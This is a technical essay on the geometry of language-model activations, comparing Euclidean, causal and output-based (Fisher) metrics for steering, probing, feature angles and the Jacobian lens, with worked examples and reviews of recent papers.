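A uniform prediction over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens is very different from the predictions a trained model usually makes. ΔᵀΣΔ is the squared logit distance from earlier, computed after subtracting the average logit change and then divided by the vocabulary size, so it also gives rare tokens too much weight.

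The next table uses the four-token model with both genders equally likely. Each step raises the log-odds of one concept by 1. Each entry is half the step's squared length, which is the quadratic estimate of KL divergence.

| Probability of a French word | Gender step, H | Language step, H | Either step, Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1% | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 0.01% | 0.125 | 0.00005 | 0.125 |

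In this model, H changes the lengths of the two concepts but keeps them perpendicular at every prediction. H⁻¹ is therefore a causal inner product, and the current prediction sets the lengths that a causal inner product leaves free. This result depends on the vocabulary covering every combination of gender and language. Without "reine", the angle between gender and language is 60 degrees when the other three tokens are equally likely, and 84 degrees when "roi" has a probability of 1% and the remaining two tokens share the rest equally.

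### Expected unembedding rows as coordinates

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, by Park and colleagues, uses the matrix that changes with the prediction. It starts from the exact Bregman formula for KL divergence at the final activation. The activation gives one set of coordinates for the prediction, called primal coordinates, and w̄, the expected unembedding row in that formula, gives a second set, called dual coordinates.

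A small step Δ in the activation changes w̄ by approximately HΔ. Because H varies with the activation, a straight line in activation coordinates is usually curved in w̄ coordinates, and vice versa.

Averaging two activations can give a different prediction from averaging their w̄ vectors. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the unembedding rows for "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" do not lie on a line. One context gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the cities' probabilities. Averaging the activations gives each city about 24% and raises "the" to about 52%, while averaging w̄ gives each city 40.5% and leaves "the" at 19%.

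Averaging two activations multiplies each token's probabilities in the two contexts and takes the square root, so it favours tokens that are likely in both, while averaging w̄ favours tokens that are likely in either. In general, averaging w̄ gives the softmax prediction with the smallest average KL divergence from the two originals.

Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. In a model that matches captions to images, they averaged the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog". The average made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did alone.

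### Steering in dual coordinates

A probe is a covector, like the unembedding rows, so it can be added to w̄. Park and colleagues call this dual steering. For a small step, adding a multiple of the probe β to w̄ moves the activation along H⁻¹β. Steering with the causal inner product moves the activation along Σ⁻¹β instead, using the same matrix for the whole path.

Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", whose unembedding rows are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The probe for gender is the row of "mother" minus the row of "father", or (2, 0). The table compares two ways of making "mother" and "father" equally likely.

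| | father | mother | friend | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0 |
| Straight step along the probe | 36.4% | 36.4% | 27.3% | 0.442 |
| Dual steering | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% | 0.399 |

Adding the probe to w̄ moves probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". A straight step also makes "friend" more likely. In this example, Σ⁻¹β points along the probe, so steering with the causal inner product gives the same result as the straight step.

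Dual steering selects the activation z whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the old prediction, among all activations with the required probe reading β · z. The gradient of this divergence with respect to z is the change in w̄. At the minimum, the gradient must be parallel to β, because otherwise a small move that keeps β · z constant would reduce the divergence.

Park and colleagues show that the same point best preserves off-target probabilities if the probe fully determines the concept's probability and the prediction divides into a concept and unrelated content. The total KL then has one part for the concept, which is the same for every activation with the required probe reading, and one part for everything else. In the example, the concept part is 0.399 nats for both methods, while the other part is 0.043 nats for the straight step and zero for dual steering.

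H is often nearly singular. If almost all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", H has almost no variation between "father" and "mother", so no small step moves w̄ in that direction. Park and colleagues therefore use H + αI with α = 0.005, take a short step, recompute H and repeat. The damping first spreads probability over more tokens. Damping with αΣ instead of αI would keep the path independent of the coordinates.

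They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. For Gemma, they took activations from 10,000 text sequences and used more than 300 pairs of tokens. They selected contexts where the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of a concept and together had a probability of at least 70%. For each concept they computed two probes, one from the difference in average activations and one from the difference in average w̄.

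Both steering methods could make the target concept almost certain. At the same concept probability, dual steering generally moved less probability to unrelated tokens, caused less off-target KL and changed the ranking of the other tokens less. In one example, the aim was to change the next word after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from "maintain" to "maintains". Straight steps gave considerable probability to "to" along the way. When MetaCLIP-2 was steered from "a photo of one cat" toward a dog, straight steps temporarily made a picture with both animals the top match.

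Straight steps along the difference between average activations often kept the total probability of the paired tokens steady and the off-target KL low, although the ranking could still change. This fits the earlier point that such a difference is already a displacement.

The theorem's conditions did not hold exactly in these models. For the same probe reading, activations on the dual path usually had a lower concept probability than natural activations, so the probe did not fully determine the concept. The experiments compared dual steering only with Euclidean steering, so they don't show how much of the improvement a fixed matrix such as Σ would have achieved.

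Park and colleagues also criticise earlier work, including the 2023 paper, for judging steering by differences between logits. The straight step in the table raises the probability of "friend" by 12 percentage points without changing its logit.

### Random vectors also become perpendicular

Whitening multiplies every unembedding row by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the covariance of the rows equal to the identity matrix. The causal inner product of two rows is the ordinary dot product of their whitened versions. The main objection to it is that whitening makes almost all vectors perpendicular, whether or not the concepts they represent are separable.

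*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tests this on a later version of the framework, presented in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). The later version gives vectors to features that have no natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. It also predicts perpendicular vectors in hierarchies. For example, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Park, Choe and colleagues report support from more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

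The critics reran the published code with three controls. In the first, words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, though opposites would be expected to have negative values. In the second, categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same perpendicular pattern as animals. In the third, they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with random numbers, and the pattern remained.

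High dimensionality partly explains cosines near zero. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. Whitening can also make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, but whitening still makes the vectors nearly perpendicular. A cosine near zero therefore supports the theory only if it is clearly closer to zero than these effects alone would make it.

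A reader's comment on the essay questioned what the original plots could show, because the mammal words help define both the mammal axis and the animal axis, so they would land in the expected corner for almost any set of words.

According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the proponents responded to the objection by reporting that the predicted cosine in a hierarchy is close to zero. The survey argues that the contrast with random vectors is largely trivial. If the vector for "mammal" is perpendicular to a random vector r, subtracting r from it must give a vector that is not perpendicular to r. If the two original vectors have equal length, the cosine between the difference and r is about −0.71.

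A better defence looks at which concepts are not perpendicular. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this for eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They accept that whitening can make vectors nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. But they compared all 28 pairs of languages, along with three other concepts, and found that the departures from perpendicular followed known relationships between languages.

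But some departures would appear even with random rows. If the whitened rows of "king", "roi" and "König" were perpendicular and equally long, the changes from "king" to "roi" and from "king" to "König" would have a cosine of one half, because both start from "king". If two lists of equal length share half their words in this way, the cosine of their average directions is about one quarter. Of the 378 comparisons between two of the 28 language pairs, 168 involve a shared language. The original experiment has the same problem, because its verb concepts reuse words such as "accept".

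The other 210 comparisons are more informative. For example, Marinov and colleagues found that the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text, and no shared word list explains this. Running the same word lists through a random unembedding matrix would show how much of the overlap comes from the lists.

They also report that the four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron that is nearly perpendicular to the direction for the whole family. Four random points in high-dimensional space almost always form a tetrahedron too, and the nonsense categories in the essay did the same. Adding language directions to the activations shifted the log-odds as expected, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

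### Which tokens define the matrix

Weighting every token equally is a convention, and the vocabulary depends on how the developers chose to split text. In the four-token model, removing "reine" changes the angle between gender and language from 90 to 60 degrees. Such gaps are common; LLaMA-2, for example, has no single token for "princess". Its tokens "bas" and "est" are French words that also form parts of English words such as "basin" and "estuary". Two models trained on the same text could have different matrices because one uses a larger vocabulary.

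Park, Choe and Veitch avoid weighting tokens by how often they occur because separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text for reasons unrelated to the concepts themselves. Frequency weights would bring those correlations into the matrix.

Weighting the rows by token frequency would not give the average Fisher matrix either. If we choose contexts at random and draw each token from the model's prediction, the total covariance of the rows is the average of the Fisher matrix H plus the covariance of the mean row w̄ across contexts. The second term depends on how much predictions differ between contexts, which is irrelevant to how sensitive any one prediction is to a small step.

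Relying on token pairs also limits the method. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no token pair, because no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Other pairs can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

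Nguyen and Leng replace the token pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts. They subtract the activations in each pair, divide each difference Δ by its length and add the results. One version uses Euclidean length, and the other uses √(ΔᵀΣΔ), the length that matches the causal inner product. Dividing by the second length reduces the weight of differences that spread the logits widely. Σ affects only these weights, because the differences are already displacements and need no conversion. Nguyen and Leng report better results than earlier methods in monitoring and steering LLaMA models.

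### Earlier layers

All of these derivations require the activation to feed directly into the unembedding matrix. Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems in the 2023 paper and in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore apply only to the last layer, and that using them to justify claims about intermediate layers goes beyond what they prove. Park, Choe and Veitch also say that their work does not address intermediate layers.

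Σ can be pulled back to an earlier layer in the same way as H, which gives JᵀΣJ. Applying Σ directly at that layer treats J as the identity matrix. J depends on the input, so JᵀΣJ varies between activations even though Σ is fixed.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, propose a different fixed matrix that can be used at any layer. They look for a set of directions, called "atoms", that can reproduce every activation by combining a few at a time. They define the atomic inner product as one that makes the atoms perpendicular. If the columns of D are the atoms, its matrix is (DDᵀ)⁻¹, up to a constant. Unlike the causal inner product, the atomic inner product uses activations instead of unembedding rows.

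The paper found that the typical angle between two activations was not 90 degrees under Euclidean geometry in any of the model families it examined, and that the atomic inner product moved it back to 90. It uses a type of sparse autoencoder to find the atoms, then measures how much of the activations' variance they explain and how reliably they can be told apart, which it scores as stability. Ordinary sparse autoencoder features explained 48.8% of the variance and scored 68.2% on stability, while the atoms reached 99.9% and 99.8%.

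The objection about whitening also applies here. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, using (DDᵀ)⁻¹ as the inner product makes any linearly independent set of atoms exactly perpendicular. If there are many more atoms than dimensions and their lengths under the new inner product are about equal, the typical cosine between two atoms is at most about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, even if the atoms are random vectors. Perpendicular or nearly perpendicular atoms are therefore weak evidence that a model uses them. The high share of variance explained is separate evidence, because random atoms would not reproduce the activations using only a few at a time.

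(DDᵀ)⁻¹ also contains no information about the layers that follow. If two networks produced the same activations but only one used a certain direction to make its prediction, they would have the same atomic inner product but different pulled-back metrics G.

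## Whether the metric changes with the input

A fixed matrix, such as one built from the unembedding rows, is the same for every input. The pulled-back metric G is computed at one activation in one context, so it may not describe the next input at all. How well a single measurement of G applies to other inputs depends on how quickly G changes with the activation and context.

### Two sources of variation

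G = JᵀHJ can change because H changes or because J does. H depends only on the predicted probabilities, because the unembedding rows are fixed. J depends on the activation, through the nonlinear layers that follow it, and on the rest of the context, through attention.

In the three-token example, the final activation (ln 2, 0) gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and the first entry of H is 0.25. At (5, 0), "yes" has a probability of 98.7% and the entry is about 0.013. The same small step along the first axis therefore produces about 1/19 as much KL divergence at (5, 0) as at (ln 2, 0).

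The change in H alters the relative lengths of steps in different directions as well as the overall scale. With the J used earlier, which doubles the second number, a step along the second axis had three times the squared length of an equal step along the first. At (5, 0), the ratio is only about two, and the top eigenvector of G has turned by about 9 degrees.

J can change with the input. Suppose that h₃, the third number of the earlier layer, records whether the speaker agrees to a request. Agreement makes "yes" more likely after "May I sit here?" and less likely after "Do you mind if I sit here?" Suppose also that a rise of 1 in h₃ raises the logit of "yes" by 1 after the first question and lowers it by 1 after the second, and that "yes" has a probability of 50% after both. Then H is the same in both contexts, but J has opposite signs.

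Two contexts can be equally sensitive to each direction on its own but differ in their sensitivity to combinations of directions. The diagonal entry of G for h₃ is 0.25 in both contexts, because squaring removes the sign, but the entry that links h₃ to the first number is 0.25 for "May I" and −0.25 for "Do you mind". Raising both numbers by 0.1 therefore causes a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats for "May I" and none for "Do you mind".

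### How far a measurement at one point reaches

Picozzi measured how a prediction made with G at the starting point weakens as steps grow. He changed a model's preference between two answers in two ways, by stepping along the gradient and by stepping in the direction that G selects. Before each intervention, he used G to predict how many times more the gradient step would disturb the output than the other step, for the same change in preference. He then measured the actual ratio in 11 models at three intervention fractions, which set the size of the change.

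| Intervention fraction | Measured advantage divided by predicted advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.918 |
| 0.03 | 0.860 |
| 0.10 | 0.755 |

These averages weight each model equally, and the value fell at both stages in every model. At the largest fraction, a predicted tenfold advantage would typically turn out to be about 7.5-fold. The numbers do not measure how accurately the formula predicts a single KL divergence. Each one compares two KL divergences, so if the formula overestimated both by 20%, the ratio would not change.

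Picozzi also tried to predict which interventions would lose the most advantage. He used the part of the third-order term that depends on the skewness of the logit changes, which takes only one forward derivative to compute. In models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, its rank correlation with the lost advantage was between 0.49 and 0.75 for moderate interventions. The correlation changed sign for larger interventions, so the skewness is a useful predictor only over a limited range.

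### Plateaus and sudden jumps

At best, the metric loses accuracy gradually. But experiments from 2024 found that the output can stay almost constant over a long stretch of activation space and then change abruptly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations of two prompts just after the first layer. They replaced the first prompt's activation with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation had moved in Euclidean distance. Because they measured before the unembedding, H does not affect the curve, and any unevenness in it comes from J.

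If the layers were linear, the distance would grow in a straight line. It nearly did for similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" as the last token. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" as the last token, the curve was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions.

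They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in the Qwen2 and OLMo model families, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. The curves were close to straight in untrained models and became sharper during training. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the jump was smoother, though still clear, when they intervened after the seventh layer instead of the first.

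In the tests with unrelated prompts, the path ends with an activation from one prompt placed in the context of another, a combination the model never produces. Some of the jump may therefore reflect this mismatch rather than a border between two natural predictions. The examples with a shared beginning do not have this problem, but there are only six of them.

The jumps are also not simply the bends of a piecewise linear network. When Janiak and colleagues moved between two dissimilar prompts, they usually saw one jump, while hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates changed sign. (A gate is a unit that controls how much of another unit's signal passes through.) Most of these bends evidently have little effect on the output. Requiring an activation to stay within one linear region, as the exact theory of equivalence classes does, would be far stricter than requiring the output to stay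 about the same.

The metric is small inside a stable region, so it will underestimate the effect of a step that crosses the region's edge. The same problem arose in the network with the ReLU term, where the third number had no effect on the output until it passed 1. Near an edge the metric is large, but it applies only over a short distance.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tested whether these plateaus surround every point or only the activations that a model actually produces. The experiments used activations at the last token of ten-token prompts, near the start of GPT-2 Small. Each starting activation was moved 100 steps of length 0.5 in a fixed direction; activations typically had a length of about 56. Real activations had flatter surroundings than points drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same mean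 and covariance. A metric computed at artificial points can therefore exaggerate how sensitive the model is at real ones.

They also built artificial activations by combining features from a sparse autoencoder. When they matched real activations in how often the features are active and in the angles between features, the combinations behaved much like real activations as targets to move towards, but still had less pronounced plateaus as starting points. The features alone evidently do not capture everything that produces the plateau around a real activation.

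The choice of output measure affects what counts as a plateau. KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so its curve starts flat even in a linear network. A flat start on a KL curve is therefore evidence of a stable region only if it is flatter than a parabola. Euclidean distance at the final activation starts as a straight line instead. Giglemiani and colleagues used it partly for this reason, having found that KL plots tend to obscure the plateaus.

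### Which directions to compare

Whether a direction counts as sensitive also depends on the directions a researcher compares it with. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the steepest rise came after 41 steps on average when they moved towards another real activation, and after 52 steps when they moved towards a random point with matching mean and covariance. This looks like evidence that real activations lie in directions the model responds to more strongly, as Heimersheim and Mendel concluded in earlier work.

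Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this kind of comparison. The step from an activation x to a target y is y − x, so it removes what x encoded as well as adding something from y. They replaced this step with the difference between two other activations, y₁ − y₂, which does not contain x.

They moved activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small by distances from 0 to 101, across about 2 million tokens, and averaged the KL divergence at each distance. Two real activations there are typically about 82 apart. Directions that included −x changed the output more than those that did not. Once they removed that component, real and random activations gave almost the same curve. The 41 and 52 steps come from directions that include −x, so the same objection applies to them, although that experiment used an earlier layer and a different measure.

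A gap remained between these directions and completely random ones, which favour no direction over any other. It has a simple interpretation in terms of G. For a short step of length one in a random direction d, the average of dᵀGd is the trace of G divided by the number of dimensions n. If the directions instead follow the covariance C of the activations, the average is approximately

trace(GC) / trace(C)

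This is larger than trace(G)/n when G tends to be large along the directions in which activations vary most. The formula applies only to short steps, and most of the step lengths in the experiment were long.

The comparison also changed an earlier conclusion about sparse autoencoders. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction had seemed to disturb the output far too much, because it changed the output more than a completely random step of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that difference, but found that steps along y₁ − y₂ usually changed the output about as much as the reconstruction did, though the match varied by layer. They warn that they relied mainly on averages, and that individual curves followed the pattern less clearly.

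### Averaging over larger neighbourhoods

One can also try to build distant effects into the metric. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues, 2026) does this for neurons' responses to images. It starts from the observation that Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to very small changes, can be identical for two systems that differ greatly over longer distances.

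Suppose one neuron's average response rises at a constant rate until a stimulus reaches zero, then falls at the same rate. A second neuron's average response keeps rising at that rate. If both have the same constant noise, they have the same Fisher information wherever the slope is defined, because Fisher information depends on the slope squared. But the first neuron has the same average response to −1 and 1, so its responses can't be used to distinguish them, while the second neuron's can.

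To include such differences, they blur the stimulus with Gaussian noise of variance t and calculate the Fisher matrix Fₜ of the blurred problem. They average it over a neighbourhood of the same width and add up the results for every t:

G_multi(x) = ∫₀^∞ (average of Fₜ around x) dt

When t is near zero, the average covers only the immediate surroundings, and as t grows it covers larger distances. Half the expected trace of this matrix equals the mutual information between the stimulus and the response, which is how much can be learned about the stimulus from the response.

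Azeglio and colleagues applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, so their results are not evidence about language models. Adapting the method to activations would also require choosing how strong the noise is in each direction. Making it equally strong in every direction is a choice that depends on the coordinates, as does damping with the identity matrix.

### Averaging the Jacobian or the metric

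For language models, researchers usually average over inputs instead. Averaging J and averaging G can give opposite answers. In the example with h₃, suppose "May I sit here?" and "Do you mind if I sit here?" are equally common.

| Quantity averaged | Result for h₃ | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | In which direction does raising h₃ usually move the final activation? |
| JᵀJ | 1 | How far does it move the final activation, whatever the direction? |
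| JᵀHJ | 0.25 | How much does it change the prediction? |

The average of J is zero because +1 and −1 cancel, although h₃ affects the answer in both contexts. The squared quantities cannot cancel. If J̄ is the average Jacobian and H is the same in every context, the relation is exact:

average of JᵀHJ = J̄ᵀHJ̄ + average of (J − J̄)ᵀH(J − J̄)

The last term is never negative. A metric built from the average Jacobian therefore leaves out everything that varies between contexts, and it may have null directions that are not null in any single context.

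Averaging G over the inputs to get Ḡ is the right choice for a step δ that will be the same on every input. If the step is small on each input, ½δᵀḠδ approximates the mean KL divergence over those inputs, but it need not be accurate for any single one. Suppose half of the inputs give the final activation (ln 2, 0) and half give (5, 0). For a step of 0.1 along the first axis, Ḡ gives an estimate of 0.00066 nats. The actual values are 0.00125 at (ln 2, 0) and about 0.000066 at (5, 0), so the estimate is about half the first value and ten times the second.

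The uncertain prediction contributes 95% of that average. Dividing each G by its trace would give every input equal weight, but the average would no longer estimate mean KL divergence.

The inverse of the average metric also differs from the average of the inverse metrics, which matters because turning a gradient into a displacement requires dividing by the metric. Along the first axis, the average of the two entries is about 0.13, and its inverse is 7.6. Inverting the entries separately gives 4 and 76, which average 40. An average metric can therefore be accurate for the mean effect of a fixed step on the output and still give badly scaled steps when a researcher designs a separate intervention for each input.

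### The Jacobian lens

The main argument for averaging J comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026. They wanted to know which words an activation inclines a model to say, now or later. They argue that the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of that concept in this context. Averaging over contexts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

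For each layer, they compute

J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

where h(t) is the activation at token position t, h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at position t′, and the average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text. Multiplying an activation by J̄ and applying the model's usual normalisation, unembedding and softmax gives a score for every token. They call this the Jacobian lens. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J̄ also gives one direction per token at the earlier layer.

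For example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through copying "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers, although the model was about to write the rest of the word.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, which amounts to setting J̄ to the identity matrix. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier layers. In roughly the first third of the network, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that makes each layer's activation predict the model's output. The researchers found that it tends to skip ahead to the final answer, because it can use anything that correlates with that answer.

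Interventions provide stronger evidence that the averaged directions mean the same thing in different contexts. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. When they swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

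They repeated the test with concept directions obtained separately, from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each direction into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, then scaled both parts to the same length. The lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%, even though the lens part made up only 6–7% of the original direction's variance.

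The researchers also tried counting only effects at the current position, holding the attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives, and changing the number of contexts they averaged over. They report that their qualitative results were robust to these choices.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts that the lens works and reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer found that averaging over 10 prompts of 128 tokens seems to be enough. This is plausible for a part of J that varies independently between prompts. Averaging over 10 prompts would shrink that part to about a third of its size, and averaging over 1,000 to about 3%.

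According to the review, most of the measured gain over the logit lens comes from including later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball at the word "Jordan", though "basketball" is an unlikely next word. The retrieved fact affects the output only if his sport comes up later, so a next-token metric would miss it, as in the earlier example about France.

The reviewer also calls the average a crude approach that finds noisy directions, and expects the noise to harm interventions more than reading. Removing a noisy direction removes only part of the concept, and adding it also adds the error.

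The lens can work well even when J varies a great deal, as long as the variation cancels, so none of this shows that J is nearly constant. In the example with h₃, the lens would show no link between agreement and "yes", however strongly agreement affected each answer. If a change matters at only one later position in a hundred, averaging over all of them divides its effect by a hundred, so the size of J̄ is also not an estimate of any particular effect.

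### Averaging the metric over reference prompts

Picozzi averaged G to find one change to a model's activations that he could reuse on many prompts. He wanted the change to make a model prefer true statements, or agree less readily with the user, without disturbing its predictions on a chosen set of reference prompts.

For each goal, he averaged the gradient over four donor prompts. He converted it into a displacement in three ways: with the ordinary Euclidean metric, with G averaged over the donors, and with G averaged over four reference prompts. He recomputed the gradients and metrics as the displacement grew, and stopped each method when it reached the same change in preference on the donors. He measured the disturbance as the KL divergence summed over a continuation of each reference prompt.

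In four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the displacement from the reference metric caused about a sixth to a third as much disturbance as the Euclidean displacement, and at most half as much as the displacement from the donor metric. Applied unchanged to eight new prompts per goal, the reference displacement moved the average preference in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, goal and size.

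The gap between the two averaged metrics is direct evidence that the choice of inputs matters, because the goal and the donors' gradients were the same and only the prompts used to compute the metric differed. If G were nearly the same everywhere, the two averages would have given similar displacements.

But Picozzi measured disturbance on the same reference prompts he used to build the metric. The continuations add new token positions but not new contexts. He used the new prompts to test whether the change in preference carries over, not whether the disturbance stays low elsewhere. A metric built from four prompts can also miss directions that matter for other text. Measuring the disturbance on a separate set of reference prompts would show how much of the advantage remains.

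### Testing whether a metric is stable

To test whether one metric works for many inputs, a researcher can divide the inputs into types. Useful divisions include the language or kind of text, the position in the sequence and how certain the model's prediction is, since each can change H or J. The researcher sets aside some inputs of every type and averages G over the remaining inputs within each type.

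To compare the leading directions, let the orthonormal columns of U_A and U_B be the k strongest directions for types A and B. Their overlap is the sum of the squared entries of U_AᵀU_B, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/n for random subspaces of an n-dimensional space, so 20 directions in GPT-2 Small would overlap by about 2.6% by chance. The overlap between two halves of the data for a single type indicates the highest value to expect with the available data. Rescaling the activations beforehand, using the covariance of all types together, keeps the result independent of the original coordinates.

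Overlap can look poor for a harmless reason. If the 20th and 21st eigenvalues are almost equal, a small change in the data can exchange their directions. A second measure avoids this:

capture = trace(U_AᵀG_BU_A) / (sum of the k largest eigenvalues of G_B)

A capture of 1 means the directions chosen on type A account for as much of type B's sensitivity as the best k directions for B do.

Predictions of KL can be inaccurate even when the directions agree well. In the three-token example, moving the final activation from (ln 2, 0) to (5, 0) turns the top eigenvector by only 9 degrees. The old direction still captures about 98% of what the new one does, but the largest eigenvalue is about 25 times smaller.

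The researcher therefore also needs to predict KL divergence on the held-out inputs for steps of several lengths. For a general direction, the researcher can use the difference between two other activations, as Lee and Heimersheim recommend. The test should also include any planned intervention. Predicting each measurement with three versions of the metric helps locate the cause of an error.

| Metric that fails | Metric that still works | Likely cause |
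|---|---|---|
| The input's own G | None | The step is too long for the quadratic formula |
| The average for the input's type | The input's own G | G varies within the type |
| The average for another type | The average for the input's type | The two types need separate metrics |

When an averaged metric fails on a new input, recomputing only H for that input can show whether the change lies in the prediction or in the layers before it. The simplest way to do this is to keep a sample of Jacobians J from different contexts and combine each one with the new H. The averaging has to come after this step, because averaging J alone would cancel opposite effects.

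Researchers should report the distribution of measured KL divided by predicted KL, because a median near 1 can hide inputs on which the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. They should also state the layer, type of text and step lengths for which the metric passed. For example, they might report that at layer 6, on English news text and for steps up to length 5, the measured next-token KL was between 0.8 and 1.3 times the prediction on 90% of new inputs. Anyone who wants to use the metric on computer code, or for a step of length 20, would then know to test it again.

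## How features and concepts look under the output metric

Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space. They use its length to judge how much it matters, and its angles with other directions to judge whether two features are alike and how many features a model has. Measuring lengths and angles with the output metric G instead of the Euclidean metric can change all of these judgements.

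The inner product of two directions u and v under G is uᵀGv. Just as δᵀGδ is the variance of the logit changes that a step δ causes, uᵀGv is the covariance of the changes that u and v cause. The cosine between u and v is therefore the correlation of those changes. It is 1 when both directions change the prediction in the same way. When it is 0, the KL divergence from moving along both at once equals the sum of the divergences from moving along each separately, to second order.

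### Angles and nearest neighbours

In the three-token example, the layers after h leave its first number unchanged, double the second and discard the third. The table compares some directions when "yes", "no" and "maybe" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

| Pair of directions | Euclidean cosine | Cosine under G |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.58 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
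| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0, 5) and (0, 0.1, 5) | 0.9996 | −0.58 |

The first two axes are perpendicular in Euclidean geometry, but one raises the logit of "yes" and the other that of "no", and these changes have a correlation of −0.58. Raising both components together therefore changes the prediction less than the two separate steps would suggest. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) differ only along the null direction, so they change the prediction identically. In the last row, a large third component makes two directions almost parallel in Euclidean geometry, although one makes "yes" more likely and the other "no".

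The number of features can change too. Suppose a researcher starts with (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 1), and merges any two features whose cosine exceeds 0.9. Using Euclidean cosines, the researcher merges (1, 0, 5) with (0, 0, 1), which leaves two features. Under G, the researcher merges (1, 0, 5) with (1, 0, 0), and (0, 0, 1) has zero length, which leaves one. The cosine between a null direction and any other vector is undefined, because computing it would require dividing by zero. Cosines with nearly null directions are defined, but small numerical errors can change them a great deal.

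G can reverse the order of nearest neighbours. If three activations each differ from a starting point along one axis, by 0.3 along the second, 0.4 along the first and 5 along the third, their distances under G are 0.26, 0.20 and 0. Clusters can change for the same reason. If the third coordinate is near 0 for half the inputs and near 5 for the rest, a Euclidean clustering method would probably group the inputs by that coordinate, while a method based on G would ignore it.

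Clustering needs a single distance for each pair of activations, but G changes with the activation, so it can give a different distance at each end of the pair. An averaged metric Ḡ avoids this. If one factors Ḡ as LᵀL and multiplies every activation by L, ordinary clustering software will use distances under Ḡ. One can instead compute the Fisher–Rao distance between the two predictions, without using the activations, but that gives no information about individual features.

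Under the causal inner product, the angle between two directions is the same for every input, whereas under G it depends on the model's prediction. If the model gives "no" a probability of one in a million and "yes" a probability of two thirds, the cosine between the first two axes is about −0.001 instead of −0.58. A claim that two features are orthogonal under G must therefore specify the inputs it applies to.

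Cosine similarity under G also needs a different baseline. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically have a Euclidean cosine of about 0.036. The median effective rank of G at layer 3 was about 18. If G had 18 equally strong directions and no others, the typical cosine under G would be about 0.24, and unequal strengths with the same effective rank would make it larger. A cosine of 0.1, which would be notable in Euclidean geometry, would therefore be unremarkable under G.

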